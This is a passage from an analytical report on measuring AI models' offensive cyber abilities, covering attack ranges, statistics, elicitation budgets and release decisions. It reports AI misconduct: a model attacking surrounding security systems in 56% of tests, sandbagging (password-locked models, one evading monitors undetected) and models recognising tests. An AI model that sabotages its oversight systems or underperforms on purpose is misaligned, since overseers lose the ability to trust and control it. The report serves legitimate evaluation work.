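The other half of AgentCyberRange consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 43 on an attack path and 113 decoys. The agent receives the address of one entry point and has to take over as much as it can. It scores by placing marker files on the machines it breaks into, and some files can be placed only with full control of the machine. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, completed 31.7% of these tasks on average. When the team told it where the weaknesses were, the figure rose to 46.3%, so it lost some of its score by missing weaknesses it could have exploited. After breaking into a company wiki, for example, agents failed to search it thoroughly for passwords that would have let them go further.

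Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0% after Liu and colleagues excluded 12 trials in which it refused to attack for safety reasons. The refusals make the score a less certain measure of what the model can do, as in Meta's tests of its own models. Academics who test commercial models usually have this problem, but a government institute can ask the developer for a version that does not refuse.

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones". It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside.

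In the April 2026 report, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

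A run that stops partway is harder to interpret. The April version of Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a second range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also acknowledges that a stalled run does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because better software around the model may fix the planning problem fairly cheaply.

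AISI has since run The Last Ones on models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a full run with it cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The baseline for judging a new commercial model should now include both of these open-weight models.

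### What ten runs can establish

The same model can do well in one run on a range and badly in the next. In one run on AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 tried a standard attack tool against a machine and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took the machine over. A success rate from ten runs is therefore an estimate of how often the model would succeed over many runs.

A confidence interval puts limits on that estimate. Testers calculate a 95% interval by a method that, over many experiments, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For small numbers of runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the limits are:

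(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10 runs, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10. The top line comes to 0.492 ± 0.343 and the bottom line to 1.384, which gives limits of about 11% and 60%. The results on The Last Ones then look like this:

| Model | Finished the range | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
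| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The later version of Mythos Preview finished six of its ten runs and the earlier version finished three, but ten runs of each are too few to establish that the later version is better. Their intervals overlap between 31% and 60%. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so it helps to test the difference directly. If both versions were equally good and luck decided which 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, the later version would still get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%. At $85 a run, that is roughly $3,600 per version, though a newer model may cost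 more.

Even the gap between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview, zero against three, would arise by luck about one time in ten. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and its results in other tests are stronger evidence that it was better. The average is more informative because it reflects how far each run got, not only whether it finished. The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower three times, which the April version never did, and this is some further evidence that it had improved.

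For some decisions, the lower limit on a model's success rate matters more than the ranking. A threshold usually depends on whether a model can do something, and one genuine success shows that it can. Even if the true rate were only 11%, an attacker who could try many networks would still get into some of them.

These intervals reflect only chance variation between repeated runs on one network. A thousand runs of The Last Ones would narrow them to a few percentage points, but the evidence would still come from a single simulated company. AISI therefore treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its larger set of small tasks.

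### AISI's time horizons

AISI uses that larger set to estimate how fast models are improving. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then compares those times with a model's success rates. The model's time horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a fairly low computing budget, which AISI keeps constant so that it can compare models across years.

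In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

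The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. METR, a research non-profit, has published results for software engineering that imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The tasks are the weaker part of the estimate. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve.

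By May 2026 the best models could solve nearly every task in that set. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the budget limit. When a model almost never fails, evaluators can't tell from the data how long a task would have to be to make it fail, so the upper end of the range of possible horizons is very uncertain.

The name "time horizon" can also mislead. The tasks are self-contained exercises, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a compiled program does. A model that reliably solves twelve-hour exercises may not be able to carry out a twelve-hour intrusion, where it would have to choose its own targets and deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. Ranges test those abilities, but AISI had only two in May, so it did not use them to calculate horizons.

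### Defended networks

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real security team might respond to an alarm by cutting off the attacker. In a long attack, small risks of detection at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose a model finishes the range 60% of the time, and each of the 32 steps in a real network carries an independent 5% chance of detection that ends the attack. The chance of completing all 32 steps undetected would be about 19%, so the model's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. The 5% is invented, and detection often comes too late to stop the attack.

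Models have not been especially stealthy. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an analysis of AI export controls, cites a March 2026 NCSC assessment that attacks by models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, Liu and colleagues saw agents repeatedly set off honeypots, decoy systems meant to catch intruders. But when antivirus software deleted an agent's tools, the agent could often alter them and carry on.

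Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking AI agent on a set of ranges, then ran it again while a second AI agent secured machines and responded to intrusions. The attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its goals without the defender, depending on the range, and 0% to 55% with it. In one military scenario, the attacker controlled all 16 machines without the defender and none with it.

Employees of a company that makes security AI and a company that sells cyber ranges wrote the study, so they have a commercial interest in showing that both products are useful. Their less flattering results make the study more credible. In one company network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the leading model. But it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. Whether a range includes defenders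 therefore matters less than whether they are competent.

AISI then spent five months building a network that is harder to attack, a simulated research company called "Zero Energy", with advice from the NCSC and help from the security firm SpecterOps. The network has stronger access controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI planted no route through it, so a model has to discover one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

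On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Wilson intervals put their true success rates above 76% and 74% respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had only ten attempts, its interval would end at 28%, far below those of the other two, so a small number of runs is enough to show the difference. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

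A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no passwords, so they skipped part of the work of getting in. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and a built-in Windows protection that didn't run properly in the simulation. The result is still good evidence that these models can find their own way through a hardened network. But nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether the models could avoid a security team while doing so.

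Some differences between ranges and real networks make the real ones easier to attack. Zero Energy has no employees to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies have. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks unaided.

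In all these range tests, the model worked alone. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, although Google DeepMind and Meta define their thresholds by it. A skilled person could steer a model away from dead ends and mistakes that defenders would notice, so the two together may be more dangerous than either alone. Measuring uplift would require testing people on the same range with and without the model.

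Sceptics also argue, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against the idea that a high benchmark score means immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do, because the public version had safeguards that testers often switch off, and because criminals may take months to build a new tool into their work.

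## Drawing out a model's full ability

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and a run ends when its budget is used up. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have seen Claude Mythos Preview complete only some of the steps, but with larger budgets the model finished all 32 several times. One genuine success proves that a model has an ability, but a failed test shows only that the model did not succeed by the method the testers tried.

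### The lower-bound argument

Take one fixed task, and let *p*(*r*) be the rate at which a model succeeds when testers use elicitation route *r*. The model's capability *C* is its best rate over *R*, the set of all routes open to somebody with a given amount of money, time and skill:

*C* = max { *p*(*r*) : *r* in *R* }

Testers try only a smaller set of routes, *T*. Every route in *T* is also in *R*, so the best rate in *T* can't be higher than the best rate in *R*:

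max { *p*(*r*) : *r* in *T* } ≤ *C*

Tests give a lower bound on capability. Trying another route can raise that bound but never lower it. Suppose 99 routes never work and the hundredth works 60% of the time. The average success rate is 0.6%, but the capability is at least 60%, because an attacker who learns of the hundredth route has no reason to use the others. A single new route, even one an outsider finds by accident, can therefore overturn a conclusion based on months of failed attempts.

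The argument concerns true success rates, but testers see only scores from a limited number of runs. If ten routes each work 10% of the time and testers run each one ten times, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one route will score 30% or more by luck. Testers who report the best score will therefore often overstate what the model can do. They can correct for this by running the top-scoring route again and reporting only the new runs.

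A success also proves the ability only under the conditions of the test, which on AISI's ranges did not include active defenders.

### Safeguards and agent software

Leaving the safeguards on can mean testing the wrong model. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber work, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far ahead of both on skills such as exploit development. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would have learned very little about the underlying model's cyber abilities.

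The evaluator also has to choose the agent software, which turns the model's text into commands, returns the results and records what happened. Attackers can rewrite this software without touching the model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could gain from a small open-weight model without expert advice or a stronger model to learn from. They let the model redesign its own workflow, and separately let it rewrite its instructions after each failure, using the record of what went wrong. Rewriting the instructions worked best. Success on a set of puzzles from a high-school competition rose by more than 40% over the baseline, for less than $36 of computing.

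That figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The 58% baseline is the success rate for single attempts, while the improved result allows several, so part of the gain comes from trying again. The puzzles were also easy. Still, any criminal could afford $36, and an evaluator who kept the original software and counted only single attempts would have missed the gain.

### Computing budget

In recent tests on cyber tasks, the computing budget may have changed results more than any other choice. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular raised their limits far above the usual settings and found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 each on average,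 and all cost less than $60.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. An increase of that size could take a model across a threshold without any change to the model.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that limit, every model's success rate was still rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so the tests did not find the highest rate any of them could reach.

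Extra computing doesn't help this much in every subject. On one software engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual computing budget and the score rose by 0.3 percentage points. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its normal budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, which it can usually do in hacking by testing whether an exploit works.

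The token budget also affects AISI's time horizon estimates. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the set that AISI described in May, so the second figure is probably an extrapolation, and the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. AISI found that a task a person finishes in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work would take billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most like a real intrusion.

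### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. One success is enough for an attacker, who can usually tell which attempt worked. At AISI's average of $10 a run, the 50 attempts would cost around $500.

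Testers who have already run a task *n* times and seen *c* successes can estimate the same chance without assuming a value for *p*. They ask how often a random choice of *k* of those runs would include a success:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. One success in twelve runs gives an estimated 50% chance of at least one success in six attempts.

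Real attempts are often not independent. A model might average 5% because it always breaks into one target in twenty and never into the other nineteen. Fifty attempts at a randomly chosen target would then have the same 5% chance of success as one. More commonly, a model makes similar mistakes each time without repeating itself exactly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by replacing *k* with *k*^α, where α is below 1 when repeated attempts add less than independent ones would. If α were 0.5, fifty attempts would count as about seven, and the 92% would fall to about 30%.

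Wei and colleagues distinguish systems where earlier attempts have lasting effects from those an attacker can reset. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, and a server may block the attacker's address, so he may get only one try. If he has a copy of the program on his own machine, he can start over as often as he likes. The single-attempt success rate is therefore a better guide to attacks on a live, well-watched network, while the repeated-attempt rate is more informative about searching software for flaws.

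Failures need the same care, because a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in one test out of twenty. That rate is the highest compatible with ten straight failures at 95% confidence, and it comes from solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.26. (The 28% upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval.) Bringing the limit down to 1% would take about 300 straight failures. Even then, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt and 50 independent attempts would succeed about 40% of the time.

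### Expert help and further training

Human help raises scores but makes them harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 did much better on AgentCyberRange when testers told it where the weaknesses were. A person who supplies that information has done part of the attack, so the score reflects the work of both the person and the model. The combined result still matters for a threshold if real attackers have such a person on the team, as many do. Evaluators can report results with and without hints, and describe the hints in enough detail for readers to judge how much skill it took to provide them.

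Further training is the most expensive route, and it matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b in 2025, before the company released the model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They gave it a terminal with security tools and web access, and blocked sites that carried solutions.

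After the training, scores on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints. Several other methods each added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many when searching open-source code, but would be unlikely to against a live system while trying to stay hidden. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High even after this training.

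This result is too dated to be a guide to current models. The retrained model failed mostly because of general weaknesses: it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Newer models are better at long tasks, so training in hacking might improve them more. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that the training data contained no real zero-days and that the agent software was basic. Useful training does not always need a large budget. Wei and colleagues retrained their small model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it improved on puzzles it had not seen. When they trained it for longer, its solutions became less varied and it gained less from repeated attempts.

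### Models that recognise a test or underperform

The argument so far depends on the model trying equally hard in every setting, which it may not do if it can recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The twelve scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

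These scores show that models can recognise tests when asked, which is different from noticing a test unprompted and acting on that knowledge. Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behaviour, and prompting it led to less.

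 That work measured honesty rather than hacking skill, so it is only indirect evidence that capability scores are wrong.

A model that recognises a test could distort its score in either direction. If it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the score is still a valid lower bound on its ability, but it may be far too low. If the model recognises a benchmark and looks up the answers, the score is no longer a valid lower bound. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that such a score partly measures web research.

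Sandbagging is hard to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some of five models to do worse unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. When allowed to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

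Retraining was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. Retraining on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it was a poor detector because it sometimes improved honest models too. This hardly matters for measuring capability, because the higher score is the better lower bound whether the model was hiding the ability or just needed an example.

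Taylor and colleagues warn that the method may restore a model with a trained-in password more easily than one that underperforms without such training. Worked examples from other tests did not help, so evaluators need a correct solution to the kind of task they are testing, which they may not have for the hardest cyber tasks. The problem is also no longer confined to specially trained models. OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. This does not establish that Astra does so unprompted.

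### When to stop searching

Testers checking whether a model has a dangerous ability can stop at the first confirmed success, but if they keep failing, they need some other way to decide when to stop.

One approach to elicitation is to use resources comparable to those of the attackers in the developer's threat scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's rule that requires this and gives it a fairly good mark, but notes that the developer doesn't say what it assumes those resources to be. The assumption matters a great deal, since matching a teenager's resources would require a very different test from matching an intelligence agency's.

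Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and the length of runs until the results stop improving, and publishing evidence that they have stopped. AISI is working on something similar, a "minimum informative budget" for each test. But results may stop improving because of the agent software or a time limit rather than the model, and on AISI's cyber puzzles they were still improving at 50 million tokens.

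Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget this is very high, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a sensible place for an evaluator to stop, and probably for a criminal who wants a profit, but a state that badly wants to enter one specific network would spend well past it.

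*R* in the definition has to be the set of routes open to an attacker with stated resources, because with unlimited elicitation every model looks dangerous. Enough retraining turns a weak model into a strong one, and enough random attempts will eventually produce an exploit. Within realistic limits, models still differ. OpenAI put heavy resources into drawing out gpt-oss's abilities and still got a reassuring result. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that gains from extra computing during use eventually level off, and that models with more training score higher with the same amount of computing during use. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training takes about 25 times as much computing during use.

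The objection is stronger when evaluators compare models. If they spend months on a new model and an afternoon on the older ones, they will overestimate the new model's uplift. A fair measure requires the same effort on the baseline models. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, and acknowledged that they were therefore underestimating the rivals.

OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't include a budget. If a model can build a working zero-day exploit for $50 million but not for $50,000, two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

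## Declaring a threshold crossed and deciding who gets access

Tests rarely settle whether a model has reached a cyber capability threshold, so whoever decides must choose how much doubt to accept. A developer can wait until someone demonstrates the dangerous ability, or act as soon as it can no longer rule the ability out. In February 2026 OpenAI put extra safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that the model was dangerous. Two months later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release after it exploited previously unknown flaws in major software. The US government has also had a process for making this decision since June 2026, and has kept most of it secret.

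### How much doubt to accept

Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a model is above the threshold. If it is, releasing it with light safeguards would cause harm *H*. Heavy safeguards would prevent that harm, but they would cost legitimate users *C* in blocked work whether or not the model is dangerous. Heavy safeguards are then worth having when

*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

If the harm would be 50 times as large as the downside of adding safeguards, a 2% chance of that harm is enough to justify adding them. Waiting for near-certainty makes sense only if the downside is almost as large as the harm. The harms that OpenAI's framework addresses are large enough to favour acting while still uncertain. But nobody has measured the harm or the downside, and real safeguards prevent only part of the harm. The downside also includes any attacks that succeed because defenders could not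 use the model.

A developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" an ability also has to decide which test results will count as ruling it out. A model's failure on a test never completely rules out the ability, so the phrase, taken literally, would apply to almost any strong model.

Anthropic used to describe its evaluations as "rule-in" or "rule-out" tests for a given threshold. It now puts less emphasis on these tests and more on an overall judgment of risk. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic acknowledges that the model scored at or near the maximum on many of its most objective tests. The remaining evidence, such as performance trends and reports from Anthropic staff, was harder to interpret.

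### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. The first release to which it applied the High safeguards was the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High but could not rule it out.

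OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill and set a passing score. Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that failed any of them was below that level.

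| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Same score as its successor | Same score as its predecessor |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Whole attacks | 15 simulated network scenarios | 8 completed at least once | 12 completed at least once |

OpenAI had judged the earlier model too inconsistent to rate as High. If the CVE-Bench score decided that, the passing mark was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so a difference of three percentage points is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be luck. The network scenarios are better evidence of a real improvement. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex worked out for itself that a server was running altered software, found a copy, analysed it and broke in. Earlier models had needed testers to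 supply key details.

OpenAI published contrary results from the security company Irregular in the same document. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench. It succeeded 86% of the time in simulated network attacks, compared with 100% for the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 72% of the time in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 80% for the older model. Irregular ran the two models with different agent software, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, if the older model was about as capable, OpenAI may have adopted the precaution one release late.

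A developer that waited for proof would not have rated GPT-5.3-Codex High on this evidence. The definition of High refers to "reasonably hardened targets", but OpenAI's network scenarios had no active defenders, and the model failed the hardest scenario about evading detection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out the uncertainty when he announced the model, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

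Despite the rating, anyone with an account could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, while OpenAI monitored what they did. Users who often made high-risk requests, such as large-scale scanning for flaws, had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI also sent some risky traffic to a weaker model. An identity check for a minority of users is much easier to justify under uncertainty than a ban. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI adopted the High safeguards.

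### Mythos Preview: withheld without a threshold

Anthropic had much stronger evidence about Mythos Preview. In its tests, the model on its own found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of attempts on a Firefox exploit test, against 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute's results on The Last Ones supported the same conclusion.

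In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell the model generally. It gave the model to selected partners for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws before criminals and foreign governments found them with a similar model. About 150 organisations received it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

No written rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. The company has no formal cyber threshold, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". To its credit, Anthropic responded to what the model could do without waiting for a formal definition. But the decision doesn't commit it to withholding the next model with the same abilities. In June it released Fable 5, which is built on a stronger model, to the general public with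 safeguards.

Under Glasswing, a private company also decided which defenders would get a head start. Partners could search their own systems for flaws with the best tool available, while a hospital or small utility outside the programme had to wait for someone else's patch. A short list is safer because each additional partner is another place from which the model's abilities could leak, but it is less useful because attackers also target organisations that aren't on it.

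### Astra: from possible to declared

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal test results and expert assessments, and published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network access and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

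On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the definition, and this time it gave evidence. It cited the perfect score on ExploitBench and the private test on which Astra used two zero-days. OpenAI had built that test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete browser attack that took control of the computer when somebody opened a web page file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

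These abilities have been demonstrated, but declaring the threshold crossed still required judgment. The first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI described attacks on only two critical ones, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI also summarised its finding as an ability to work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow more human help than the formal wording does. OpenAI seems to have read both parts of its definition more broadly, and so more cautiously, than it had to.

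OpenAI had already tightened its controls 25 days before it formally rated Astra Critical, so the rating changed less than it otherwise would have. It had also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the main one of these runs on 28 August, four days before the declaration. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it believed it had done by the time of the declaration. If a rule applied only after a formal declaration, a developer could avoid a halt by declaring late. Acting while still unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold removes most of the incentive to delay.

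In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had to consider both malicious users and the model acting dangerously on its own. To test the second risk, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but models can often recognise tests, and OpenAI had designed this one around a type of misconduct it already knew about.

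OpenAI then set different levels of access to Astra's cyber features. The general public would get the model with safeguards that blocked advanced cyber work. A small group of testers would get the strongest cyber features first, followed by defenders approved through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version's safeguards could interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security, and would stop flagged tasks altogether for customers who ran the model through their own software, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

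### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a two-part process.

They first had to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

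They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If those partners then have a month with the model, the public could wait 60 days or more. The partner stage resembles Glasswing, except that the government would help to choose the members. Under Section 2 of the order, agencies should help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain these tools, including covered models where appropriate.

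An earlier draft allowed 90 days. In May, Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, argued that 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

The last clause of section 3 of Trump's order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Because the clause covers only that section, it did not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

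A developer can stay out of the framework, but the NSA can still designate its model, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, noted in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. Section 3 attaches no duty to the designation, so designating an unwilling developer's model has very little formal effect. It could still matter a good deal in practice if officials treated it as a reason to use their other powers.

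The order doesn't state whether the NSA director must have proof that a model has reached the threshold or may act on doubt. That choice could decide more cases than the threshold itself. Under the same threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex would have been covered if doubt were enough, but not if proof were required. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short.

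### The unpublished framework

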